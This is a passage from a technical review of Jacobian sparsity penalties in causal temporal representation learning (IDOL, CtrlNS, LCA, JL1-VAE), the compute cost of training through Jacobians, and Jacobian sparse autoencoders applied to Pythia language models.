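Reversing the transition also helps when there are instantaneous edges, because it separates them from direct delayed edges. In the earlier example, where the second variable also receives 0.5 times the present value of the first, the total derivative of 0.85 mixed a direct influence with an indirect one. For a linear model with delayed coefficients $B$ and instantaneous coefficients $M$, the noise is $(I - M)z_t - Bz_{t-1}$, so $J_d = -B$ and $J_e = I - M$. In the example, the direct delayed edge appears as −0.4 in $J_d$ and the instantaneous edge as −0.5 in $J_e$. This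 separation is possible because $r$ takes the present value of the first variable as a separate input.

### Simulation results

Li and colleagues tested IDOL on six simulated datasets, A to F, with known latents. Each had 100,000 samples, a sequence length of five and a neural network as the mixing function. They ran each method with three random seeds. All the datasets except E satisfy the theorem's sparsity assumption. The scores below are average MCCs. The β-VAE, a standard variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the KL term, ignores time. G-CaRL is designed for instantaneous edges.

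| Dataset | Latents | Delayed edges | Instantaneous edges | IDOL | G-CaRL | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| D | 8 | 64 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| E | 8 | 64 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| F | 16 | 16 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The comparisons with G-CaRL and iCITRIS are less informative than they look because neither method had the information its guarantee requires. G-CaRL needs information about which observations belong together, and iCITRIS needs information about when something has acted on a latent. Li and colleagues gave G-CaRL random groupings and iCITRIS random interventions.

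TDRL, the earlier method whose code Li and colleagues adapted, is a fairer comparison. It also uses reverse networks but has no instantaneous edges. It scored 0.94 on A, 0.87 on B, 0.90 on C and 0.59 on F. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's scores on A, but very large on F.

Datasets D and E both have every possible time-delayed edge, so a penalty on $J_d$ pushes the model to drop edges that exist. IDOL still reached 0.98 on D, where the past influences each latent separately and the latents can, in theory, be told apart without sparsity. Adding a chain of seven instantaneous edges in E reduced the score to 0.79. Dense delayed influences are therefore harmful mainly in combination with instantaneous ones, which agrees with the theory.

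For dataset A, Li and colleagues also published the learned derivatives. The six true edges range from 0.35 to 2.42, while the entries that should be zero range from 0.04 to 0.18, except for those the fixed ordering sets to zero. A threshold between 0.18 and 0.35 recovers the graph exactly, but the penalty alone did not produce exact zeros. TDRL's largest false entry is 2.55, for an edge from the past of the second latent to the third, and its smallest true entry is 1.40. In the true system, the second latent affects its own next value, which affects the third latent instantaneously. TDRL has no instantaneous edges, so it can represent this path only as a delayed edge that is absent from the true graph.

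MCC fell with more latents, fewer samples and noisier observations. With the same kind of graph, it was 0.98 for 8 latents, 0.92 for 24 and 0.86 for 32. On dataset A, it fell from 0.97 with 100,000 samples to 0.85 with 1,000. The theory excludes observation noise, and MCC fell from 0.93 at the lowest noise level tested to 0.61 at seven times that level.

The way these data were made also limits the conclusions. In the appendix's formula, the noise multiplies the influence of the other latents:

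$$z_{t,i} = (1 + h_i)\,\epsilon_{t,i},$$

where $h_i$ depends on the past latents and on earlier latents within the step. If the noise has mean zero, the expected value of every latent given the past is also zero. The past changes only the spread of the present latents. A linear regression of each step on the previous one would find no dependence at all, even with unlimited data, so these simulations do not show how IDOL compares with a linear model on data that suit both.

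As printed, the formula also violates IDOL's own variability condition. For the last latent in the order, the entry of the second kind in the derivative vector always equals the latent's own value times the entry of the first kind. With the present latents held fixed, the vectors therefore cannot all be linearly independent. The latents may still be recoverable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. High scores on such data are evidence that the estimator works there, but only indirect support for the theorem.

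### How much the penalty contributes

IDOL differs from TDRL in its instantaneous edges as well as its penalty, so comparing the two does not isolate the penalty's effect. To do that, Li and colleagues trained IDOL with and without the penalty on simulated data. The average MCC was 0.8595 (standard deviation 0.0599) with the penalty and 0.8498 (standard deviation 0.0481) without it.

These numbers do not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the sparsity constraint is crucial. The difference of 0.0097 is at most about a fifth of either standard deviation, and three seeds are too few to detect an effect that small. They also do not show that the penalty is useless. It may matter more on a system where variability alone leaves the latents ambiguous, and an L1 penalty might help most with getting the graph right, which MCC does not measure.

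In a second ablation, on recordings of people jogging, removing either the penalty or the KL term made IDOL's forecasts worse. Li and colleagues show this result only in a chart. Forecast accuracy is also indirect evidence about the latents, since a sparsity penalty can improve forecasts by preventing overfitting even if the latents are wrong.

### Later temporal models

Two later models extend this approach to dynamics that differ between periods or datasets. *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences that switch between unknown regimes, each with its own transition function. Its method, CtrlNS, has to infer both the latents and the regime at each step.

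Sparsity helps identify the regimes because merging two of them adds edges. Suppose the first variable drives the second in one regime, the second drives the first in the other, and both variables always depend on their own past. Each regime has three edges, but a single transition function covering both needs four. If the regimes' graphs differ by at least one edge, and some further conditions hold, the model with the lowest average edge count assigns every step to the correct regime.

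One of the further conditions requires each influence to vanish over some range of the influencing variable, so that influences along different paths cannot cancel everywhere. This excludes linear transitions, because a linear influence has a constant nonzero derivative.

The theory of CtrlNS counts the non-zero entries of the transition Jacobian, but its training loss instead penalises the L2 norm of the transition networks' parameters as an approximation. An L2 penalty shrinks weights without favouring exact zeros.

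The approximation nevertheless did well on simulated data. CtrlNS had an MCC of 0.967 and identified the regime correctly 98.2% of the time. TDRL had an MCC of 0.969 when given the true regimes and 0.534 without them. On Hollywood film clips, where the regimes correspond to actions, CtrlNS labelled 52.9% of frames correctly, against 50.5% without the weight penalty and 47.7% without the whole transition module. The standard deviation of the full model's score was 3.1 points, larger than the apparent effect of the penalty. These results are some evidence that a model can recover latents and regimes without differentiating its transition function, but little evidence that the weight penalty is the reason.

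*Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) penalises a transition Jacobian. It aims to transfer a forecaster or classifier from a labelled dataset to an unlabelled one, assuming that both have the same latent graph but that the strengths of the influences differ. Its model, LCA, uses the same kind of reverse network as IDOL but excludes instantaneous edges, and it puts an L1 penalty on the derivatives of the estimated noise. In LCA's theory, variation in the dynamics already identifies the latents, so the penalty is used to remove false edges among them.

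LCA then compares the graphs of the two datasets. It treats a derivative above a threshold as an edge, finds the positions where the two graphs disagree, and penalises the difference in derivatives only at those positions. Cai and colleagues don't force all the derivatives to match because that would interfere with the rest of training. The gradient flows only into the unlabelled dataset's graph, which moves towards the other one. As written, the threshold applies to signed derivatives. With additive noise, a positive influence gives a negative derivative, so the rule misses such edges unless it uses absolute values.

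On a benchmark that transfers action labels between two video collections, LCA averaged 94.3% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the best earlier method. Removing either the sparsity penalty or the graph comparison lowered accuracy, though Cai and colleagues show those results only in charts. The true latents of these videos are unknown, so accuracy cannot show whether LCA found the right variables or edges.

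### Penalising the decoder

Rhodes and Lee apply an L1 penalty to the other function in the model, the decoder $g$. Their method, JL1-VAE, is a β-VAE for single images with no transition function. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(x \mid z) + \gamma\,\|J_g(z)\|_1\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,N(0, I)\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate each column of $J_g$, the method moves one latent by a small fixed amount and measures how the generated image changes.

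The sparsity penalty is meant to determine the latent axes where an ordinary β-VAE does not. Kumar and Poole had shown that a β-VAE contains an approximate L2 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian. This aligns the latents locally with the directions that change the image most, as principal component analysis would. But if two directions change the image equally, the L2 penalty is the same for every rotation between them.

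Images of identical dots are an example of this. Suppose moving either of two dots changes 20 pixels by one unit each, and the two sets of pixels don't overlap. With one latent per dot, the L1 norm of the two Jacobian columns is 40 in total. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees makes each latent change all 40 pixels by 0.71 units, which raises the L1 norm to about 57. The L1 penalty therefore favours one latent per dot, while a sum-of-squares penalty favours neither choice because it is 40 in both cases.

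Rhodes and Lee tested this on three kinds of image, using ten latents each time:

- For small patches of natural photographs, each JL1-VAE latent mostly affected one area of the patch, while β-VAE latents affected the whole patch.
- For simulated images of three black dots, individual latents in JL1-VAE followed individual dots, which did not happen in the β-VAE.
- For images made by tiling four photographs of a robot arm, JL1-VAE separated the four arms better.

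These are visual comparisons of the decoder's Jacobian at chosen images. For the dots, Rhodes and Lee also computed two standard scores. The mutual information gap is high when one latent has much more information about a true factor than any other latent, and modularity is high when each latent has information about only one factor. To adapt both scores to small regions, they chose a random setting of the true factors, drew 10,000 examples near it, and computed the score, then averaged over 20 such regions.

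With each factor restricted to within 1% of its full range around the chosen setting, JL1-VAE scored significantly higher than the β-VAE on both measures ($p < 0.001$, ten trained models of each kind). Across the full range, the scores did not differ significantly. With a 10% restriction, JL1-VAE also beat six baseline methods, which Rhodes and Lee ran with default or mid-range settings. These results match their claim of local but not global disentanglement. The penalty compares directions at one image at a time, so latents can swap which dots they control across the frame.

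This is a serious limitation for time series, because an edge between two latents has no stable meaning if the latents exchange roles as the system evolves. A transition model fitted to such latents would have to represent the exchanges as well as the real dynamics.

### What a decoder penalty assumes

A decoder penalty, unlike a transition penalty, assumes that each latent affects few observed coordinates. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. The brightness of a lamp in a video may depend only on its own past and still change every pixel. Two dots that chase each other have dense dynamics, but at any moment each changes only a few pixels. Rhodes and Lee say their penalty may not help with photographs of a single robot arm, because the main factors all move the same object within the same part of the image.

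A decoder penalty also depends on the coordinates of the data. If each observation $x$ is replaced with $Qx$, where $Q$ is a rotation, the decoder's Jacobian becomes $QJ_g$ and its L1 norm generally changes, but the latent dynamics and the transition penalty stay the same. Pixels are a natural choice of coordinates because each object occupies a limited area of the image. We have no comparable reason to expect sparsity in the coordinates of a language model's activations.

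Where both assumptions are plausible, an analyst can combine the penalties. Li and colleagues tried this on series sampled too slowly for IDOL. Slow sampling makes a sparse graph denser. If one latent affects a second at one step and the second affects a third at the next, sampling every other step makes the first appear to affect the third directly. Adding an L1 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian raised the average MCC from 0.786 to 0.837, with standard deviations across runs of 0.085 and 0.078. The improvement is about five times the one in the ablation of the transition penalty, but smaller than either standard deviation.

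## What it costs to compute and train through a Jacobian

Rhodes and Lee used ten latents in every experiment, and Li and colleagues used at most 16 in their six simulated datasets, while an SAE for a language model has tens of thousands. Much of the difference is due to the computation a Jacobian penalty requires. The penalty uses the derivative of every output with respect to every input at every training example, and training requires differentiating those derivatives again.

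### Rows and columns

A neural network is a chain of simple operations with known derivatives. Automatic differentiation combines these derivatives by the chain rule, and it can work from input to output or from output to input.

Forward mode takes an input direction $u$ and carries it through the network alongside the ordinary calculation. The result is $Ju$, the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves along $u$. Reverse mode takes weights $v$ on the outputs and works backwards to $v^{\top}J$, the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs. In the two-variable system from the first section, forward mode with $u = (1, 0)$ gives (0.9, 0.4), the first column of $A$, which shows what the first variable influences. Reverse mode with $v = (0, 1)$ gives (0.4, 0.3), the second row, which shows what influences the second variable.

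Each pass takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the function once. Ordinary training needs only one reverse pass per example because the loss is a single number. A Jacobian with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs about $n$ passes in either mode, since each forward-mode pass yields one column and each reverse-mode pass yields one row. Forward mode therefore needs fewer passes when there are fewer inputs than outputs, and reverse mode when there are fewer outputs. Rhodes and Lee's decoder for the dot images turns ten latents into 4,096 pixels, so its Jacobian takes ten passes in forward mode and 4,096 in reverse mode. Their finite-difference estimate takes the same number of passes as forward mode.

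A known graph would reduce the number of passes, but the analyst is trying to learn the graph. Two latents that never influence the same variable can share a forward pass, because their effects appear in different outputs.

Each of IDOL's reverse networks $r_i$ has a single output, so one reverse pass through $r_i$ gives all of row $i$ of the Jacobian. The full Jacobian still takes $n$ passes, but each goes through a small network. The total number of first-layer weights grows with $n^2$, even if the hidden layers stay the same size, because there are $n$ networks with up to $2n$ inputs each. IDOL's prior needs the derivative $\partial r_i/\partial \hat z_{t,i}$ whether or not there is a sparsity penalty. A reverse pass that computes this derivative also computes the rest of the row, so removing the penalty would save little computation.

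### Differentiating the derivative

To measure a Jacobian, one computes it and stops. To penalise it, training must also find out how each weight of the network affects it. A function with one input and two weights shows what this involves:

$$f(z) = w_2 \tanh(w_1 z), \qquad J = w_1 w_2\left(1 - \tanh^2(w_1 z)\right).$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = z = 1$, $J$ is 0.42. The weight $w_1$ appears in $J$ both as a factor and inside the tanh. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $w_1$ is −0.22, because a larger $w_1$ pushes the tanh into its flat region. If training treated the slope of the tanh as fixed, it would compute a derivative of 0.42 instead, and gradient descent would lower $w_1$ to shrink $J$. But lowering $w_1$ to 0.9 raises $J$ to 0.44. Training therefore has to differentiate the slope too, which requires second derivatives.

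For a network with weights $\theta$, the gradient of the L1 penalty is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| = \sum_{i,j}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ij})\,\frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial z_j\,\partial\theta}$$

wherever no entry is exactly zero. Software does not need to list all these second derivatives. The penalty is a single number, so one further reverse sweep through the whole calculation of $J$ gives the gradient for every weight. But that calculation consists of $n$ passes, and the sweep needs the intermediate values of each. A measurement can discard a pass's intermediate values once it has the row or column, whereas a straightforward implementation of the penalty keeps all $n$ sets in memory. It must also start again at the next training step, because the weights have changed.

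Some of this memory use is avoidable. The L1 norm is a sum over columns, so a program can compute one column, differentiate its share of the penalty, add the result to the gradient and free the memory before computing the next column. The number of passes stays the same, but they run one after another instead of in parallel, which takes longer.

### Ten, a thousand and thirty thousand latents

For a single dense layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs inside a larger network, carrying one direction through the layer takes about $2n^2$ arithmetic operations, so $n$ passes take about $2n^3$. The table's figures are based on batches of 64 examples, 100,000 training steps, 4 bytes per number and a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

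| Latents | Entries in one Jacobian | Storage for a batch of Jacobians | Operations per example | Time over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26 kB | 2,000 | under 1 millisecond |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 256 MB | 2 billion | 2 minutes |
| 30,000 | 900 million | 230 GB | 54 trillion | 40 days |

These are lower bounds for one layer. They leave out the second differentiation, which multiplies the time by a small factor, and the intermediate values, which take about as much memory again for each layer of width $n$. Processors also run far below their top speed on small matrices. Even so, the arithmetic alone does not rule out a thousand latents. With thirty thousand latents, the Jacobians for one batch would nearly fill three 80 GB processors, before storing anything needed to differentiate them.

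### Measured limits

Song and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to compute a single Jacobian in IDOL's prior network, which contains the reverse networks. Both grew faster than linearly with the number of dimensions. They put the time at about ten seconds per evaluation at several thousand dimensions, and note that training repeats this millions of times. A million evaluations at that speed would take nearly four months. In their experiments, IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS did not scale beyond 16.

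Song and colleagues were proposing a linear model as the alternative, so they had a reason to emphasise how much time and memory the Jacobian takes. But they were familiar with the code, since Zijian Li, first author of the IDOL paper, also co-wrote theirs. The ten-second figure needs more caution than the memory limit. Song and colleagues also state that the calculation exceeds the capacity of modern GPUs above 1,000 dimensions, so the figure for several thousand may be a projection. It is also much larger than the arithmetic requires. Under the table's assumptions, each dense layer would take about a millisecond per example at 4,000 dimensions. A large batch or the overhead of running thousands of small networks separately could explain some of the difference. A more efficient implementation might therefore raise IDOL's limit well above 200, though probably not to 30,000.

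The limit for iCITRIS is weaker evidence about Jacobians. Li and colleagues had already found that iCITRIS ran out of memory on their dataset with 16 latents, and they attributed this to the number of latents. Song and colleagues suggest that other methods in the field use either comparable Jacobian calculations or more complex algorithms, but the memory failure does not show which of these caused it.

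Rhodes and Lee report that training on the dot images took about 45 minutes for a β-VAE and 2.5 hours for their JL1-VAE with ten latents. On patches of natural photographs, training took 9 and 23 minutes respectively. The penalty requires eleven decoder runs per image instead of one, but these can run in parallel, and total time rose only about threefold. Rhodes and Lee expect the runtime to grow roughly in proportion to the number of latents. If the additional 1.75 hours for the dot images grew at that rate, a thousand latents would add about a week and 30,000 about seven months, even if each decoder run took no longer.

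### Random projections estimate the wrong norm

There is a cheap way to penalise a Jacobian if the sum of its squared entries will do. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F^2$. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used it to make image classifiers less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. For a classifier with $C$ outputs, they draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 in output space and use

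$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\left[\|v^{\top}J\|_2^2\right].$$

One reverse pass gives an unbiased estimate, while the exact calculation needs $C$ passes. The errors partly cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 handwritten digits, a single random direction gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty, and about twice as long for a larger network on colour images. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also found no loss of accuracy from a random projection. The same idea works in forward mode with random input directions, which is one of two versions that *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives.

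The two-variable system shows why this does not carry over to L1. Its squared entries add up to 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 1.06, and its L1 norm is 1.6. Take random input directions whose coordinates are each 1 or −1. Up to an overall sign, only two outcomes are possible:

| Direction $u$ | $Au$ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.7) | 1.30 | 1.6 |
| (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 1.0 |
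| Average | | 1.06 | 1.3 |

Averaging the squares gives the right answer, but averaging the absolute values does not. In the second output, the influences 0.4 and 0.3 add in one case and nearly cancel in the other. Squaring these sums produces cross terms with opposite signs, which cancel in the average, but taking absolute values has no such cancellation. With Gaussian directions, the average sum of absolute values is about 0.8 times the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows. Penalising that quantity favours variables that nothing influences over variables with few influences.

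The Frobenius norm also cannot replace L1 when the aim is to find the right variables, because rotating the latents does not change it. The 45-degree rotation of $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$ that raised the L1 norm from 1.2 to 1.8 leaves the sum of squares at 0.90. Hoffman and colleagues note that a small Frobenius norm limits the L1 norm, which for an $n \times n$ matrix is at least the Frobenius norm and at most $n$ times it. With a thousand latents, that range is too wide to distinguish a sparse matrix from a dense one. They chose the Frobenius norm because it allows an efficient algorithm, not to produce sparsity.

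### Sampling columns

An analyst can estimate the Jacobian's L1 norm by computing only a random subset of its columns. If every set of $k$ of the $n$ columns is equally likely, the sum of the absolute values of their entries, multiplied by $n/k$, is an unbiased estimate of the full norm, and the gradient of this estimate is an unbiased estimate of the norm's gradient. In the two-variable system, the columns have L1 norms of 1.3 and 0.3, so sampling one column gives an estimate of 2.6 or 0.6, which average to the correct 1.6. Sampling rows in reverse mode works the same way.

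The estimate is noisy when a few latents account for much of the total. Suppose one of 1,000 latents has a column norm of 500 because it influences hundreds of others, and each of the rest has a norm of 0.5, for a total of 999.5. If the method samples 10 columns per step, the estimate is 500 on 99% of steps and 50,450 on the remaining 1%. The estimate is correct on average, but the penalty usually omits the latent with the largest norm and occasionally gives it 100 times the normal weight. These jumps can destabilise training unless the learning rate is low. Sampling more columns reduces the variance but saves less compute.

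### Closed forms and separate blocks

For some nonlinear functions there is an explicit formula for the Jacobian. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(z) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 z + b), \qquad J = W_2\,D\,W_1,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at the current input. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate this expression like any other part of the loss, with no derivative of an automatic derivative. The formula is not a large saving in arithmetic by itself, because multiplying the two weight matrices takes about half as many operations as running $n$ passes through both layers. The large saving comes when most latents are inactive: Farnik and colleagues compute only the $k \times k$ block between the active latents of two TopK SAEs.

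The Jacobian of a transformer's MLP also splits into one block per token. For 128 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, the full matrix would occupy 1.1 TB, but the blocks that can be non-zero need only 8.6 GB. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses this structure to study a trained language model. The full-sequence Jacobian does not fit in memory, so the paper analyzes one component at a time and processes the tokens in chunks. Attention links tokens, so its Jacobian does not split this way.

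### Measuring a large model once

Computing exact Jacobians of large language models is practical when nobody has to train through them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. For each layer, the lens uses the Jacobian from that layer's activations to those at the end of the network, averaged over token positions and prompts. The default recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

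The published procedure runs one reverse pass per output coordinate for each prompt, and each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. A model with 4,096 coordinates would need about 4.1 million reverse passes for the full set of about 1,000 prompts. This calculation happens once per model. Afterwards, the lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the model's usual conversion of activations into word scores. A rough version made with only ten prompts takes much less computation, and it still did better than the two earlier lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared it with.

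Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The largest matrices were 4,096 by 4,096. They used 1,000 text samples per layer, which gives 32,000 matrices for Llama's 32 layers. Storing all of these would take 2.1 TB, while storing only the average for each layer takes 2.1 GB in total. To simplify the calculation, they passed a single token through an isolated copy of each layer, so their matrices don't include the influence of one token on another. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does include this influence, using exact Jacobians from the middle of four open models to their last block, one token ahead, with 768 matrices per model.

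A training penalty would need much more compute than Fernando and Guitchounts used, mostly because it would cover many more examples. Song and colleagues trained their linear model on 50 million tokens. Penalising an exact Jacobian at each token would require 50,000 times as many Jacobians as Fernando and Guitchounts computed for one layer, and training would also have to differentiate each one.

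Averaging the Jacobian also discards information that a penalty uses. If $f(z) = z^2/2$, the derivative is $z$, which averages to zero when $z$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, even though the output depends on the input almost everywhere. Averaging absolute values would detect this edge and take no more computation. Computing either average once can check the edges among latents that a less computationally demanding method has already learned, but a penalty during training can also influence which latents the model learns.

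## Jacobian sparse autoencoders for language models

Farnik and colleagues can penalise a Jacobian with tens of thousands of latents on each side because they compute only the block between active latents. Their Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) relates features across one layer at one token, not across time.

### Two dictionaries around one layer

Let $f$ be an MLP layer with input $x$ and output $y = f(x)$. A JSAE consists of two TopK SAEs, one for $x$ and one for $y$. Write $e_x$ and $d_x$ for the encoder and decoder of the input SAE, $e_y$ and $d_y$ for those of the output SAE, and $\tau_k$ for the TopK rule. The function from input latents $s_x$ to output latents $s_y$ is

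$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

Reading from the right, it keeps the $k$ largest input latents, rebuilds the activation from them, runs the MLP and encodes the result. Training minimises

$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At most $k^2$ entries of $J$ can be non-zero at a token, so dividing by $k^2$ turns the sum into an average over them. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is two ordinary SAEs, which serve as the comparison in the experiments.

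A JSAE leaves the MLP's weights unchanged and searches for coordinates in which the existing computation has few strong connections, much as turning the axes back by 45 degrees revealed a diagonal transition matrix in the earlier two-variable example. A commenter on the forum post announcing the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that this makes the autoencoders' computation sparse but not the language model's, and asked why one would not prune the model's weights instead. Pruning would change the model that the method is meant to study. The identifiability theorems don't cover the JSAE's search. They assume an invertible decoder, which rules out having more latents than observed coordinates, and an SAE has many times more.

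### From a trillion entries to 1,024

A batch of 1,000 tokens with 32,000 latents on each side has 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 Jacobian entries, or about $10^{12}$. TopK makes nearly all of them zero. An output latent outside the top $k$ stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its row of the Jacobian is zero. The columns for inactive input latents are also zero because $f_s$ starts by applying $\tau_k$, which still sets an inactive latent to zero after a small change. This step doesn't alter the input values, since the input SAE has already selected $k$ latents, but without it the derivative with respect to an inactive latent could be non-zero. With $k = 32$, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries remain per token, or about a million for the batch.

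The MLPs in question have one hidden layer, so the closed form $W_2\,D\,W_1$ from the previous section applies, with an SAE matrix added at each end:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \left(W_y^{\text{enc}}\,W_2\right) D \left(W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec}}\right).$$

Here $W_y^{\text{enc}}$ contains only the $k$ encoder rows of the active output latents, $W_x^{\text{dec}}$ contains only the $k$ decoder columns of the active input latents, and $D$ again holds the slopes of the MLP's nonlinear function $\phi$ at the current token. The formula requires three matrix products, one inside each pair of brackets and one to join them. Multiplying by $D$ only rescales rows. Automatic differentiation would need $k$ backward passes to compute the same block.

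With two active latents on each side and two hidden units, the calculation might be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At another token with the same active latents, the outer matrices stay the same and only the slopes differ. If the second slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the bottom row becomes (1.8, 1.8). The derivative between two given latents therefore varies across tokens only as much as the slopes do.

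Farnik and colleagues timed the method on Pythia-70m, the smallest of the three models they used from Pythia, a family of open language models whose names give their approximate number of parameters. On one consumer graphics card, training on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes for a JSAE pair and 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, averaged over ten runs of each. The pair therefore took 9% longer than the 66 minutes two ordinary SAEs would take at that rate. The penalty probably adds more than 9%, because a pair can collect both sets of activations from one run of the language model instead of two. Even so, a JSAE pair takes only about twice as long to train as a single SAE at this number of latents.

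### What the penalty costs in reconstruction

The main experiments used 300 million tokens, $k = 32$, and dictionaries 32 or 64 times as large as the activation vector. An L1 penalty doesn't produce exact zeros among the 1,024 active Jacobian entries, so Farnik and colleagues counted entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. On Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, JSAEs had far fewer entries above these thresholds than ordinary SAEs. The entries also became smaller overall, but comparisons of different norms suggest that most of the reduction came from greater sparsity. The reduction was larger in trained models than in randomly initialised ones.

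To measure how much this sparsity degrades the SAEs, they varied $\lambda$ and checked how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations and how much worse the language model predicted text when the reconstructions replaced the originals. With a small $\lambda$, both measures stay close to those of ordinary SAEs. The best compromise between sparsity and quality was at a $\lambda$ of around 0.5 for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and around 1 for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. On layer 7 of Pythia-160m, every quality measure worsened once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, reconstruction was generally poorer in the middle layers than in early and late ones, and they suspect that each layer needs its own coefficient.

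Almost all of the damage occurs in the output SAE. The trade-off plots understate it because they average the two SAEs' prediction scores, which halves any loss confined to one SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't identify the cause, but their formula suggests a possible one. The Jacobian contains the input SAE's decoder and the output SAE's encoder. Training rescales every decoder column to length 1, so the input SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking those columns. The output SAE can still shrink its encoder rows, which reduces every Jacobian entry but also makes the output latents too small to rebuild $y$.

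The penalty did not make individual latents harder to interpret. In the test used, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts also activate the latent. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs scored about the same on all layers of Pythia-70m and every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m. But the test rates latents one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether having fewer edges makes the layer easier to understand.

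One of the strongest edges in layer 15 of Pythia-410m joins two latents that both respond to the token before "'t" in words such as "didn't". The derivative of the output latent with respect to the input latent is about 0.40. In one text, the input latent peaked at 19.4 and the output latent at 6.2. Multiplying 19.4 by 0.40 gives about 7.8, so this input alone could account for the entire output activation, with other influences reducing it slightly.

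In three of the other four published examples, the input and output latents also respond to the same thing: the prefix "non-", fragments of German names, or food service. In the fourth, the input latent responds weakly to "there" and strongly to a verb such as "would" after it, while the output latent responds to both. Farnik and colleagues chose the five examples from the 32 pairs with the largest average derivatives, to show the range of patterns. They found the pairs generally interpretable but considered interpreting them properly an unsolved problem.

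### Whether a derivative stands for an effect

A derivative predicts the effect of removing or doubling a feature only if $f_s$ is close to linear. To test this, Farnik and colleagues took an active input latent and an active output latent, held all other input latents fixed, and measured the output latent as the input latent varied over its normal range. In a sample of 10,000 such functions, 88% were linear. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to a threshold, then jumps and continues in a straight line. The other 2% mostly had slowly changing slopes.

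In a second test, they subtracted 1 from an input latent, a large change given that active latents had a median value of 2.5. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the size of the derivative almost exactly matched the size of the resulting change for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% of pairs followed the prediction, 2.1% formed a cluster with a derivative near zero but a large change, and 0.4% lay elsewhere. For pairs in the cluster, subtracting 1 from the input typically moves it across a jump in the function. The output SAE's TopK rule can produce such a jump. Suppose the weakest active output latent has the value 0.80, the strongest inactive latent would have the value 0.79 if it were active, and the derivative is 0.02. Subtracting 1 from the input lowers the active latent to 0.78. If the other latent's value stays the same, it takes the last place in the top $k$, and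 the first latent drops to zero. The first latent therefore changes by 0.80, although the change expected from the derivative was 0.02.

A cluster of 2.1% is about 21 of the 1,024 active pairs at each token. If a sparse graph keeps a few dozen strong edges per token, omitting 21 unseen effects is noticeable, though they may reflect the SAE's selection rule more than the MLP.

Most of the pairs behind the 97.7% have negligible derivatives. The median size of the derivative among pairs in the same layer of Pythia-410m is about 0.0007. For most pairs, the test therefore confirms only that a negligible derivative goes with a negligible effect. A sparse graph depends on this because it treats those pairs as unconnected. But the 97.7% doesn't show how well strong derivatives predict large changes, which would need a separate figure.

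Both tests move one latent at a time, so they do not establish that $f_s$ is linear when several latents move together. For example, $s_1 s_2$ is linear in each latent separately, but its derivative with respect to $s_1$ is $s_2$, which can take any value. The tests also cover only latents that are already active. A large change to an input latent might switch on an inactive output latent, and the active block of the Jacobian has no entry for that effect.

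Farnik and colleagues measured how much each pair's derivative varies between tokens, which provides some indirect evidence. The figures are medians over pairs.

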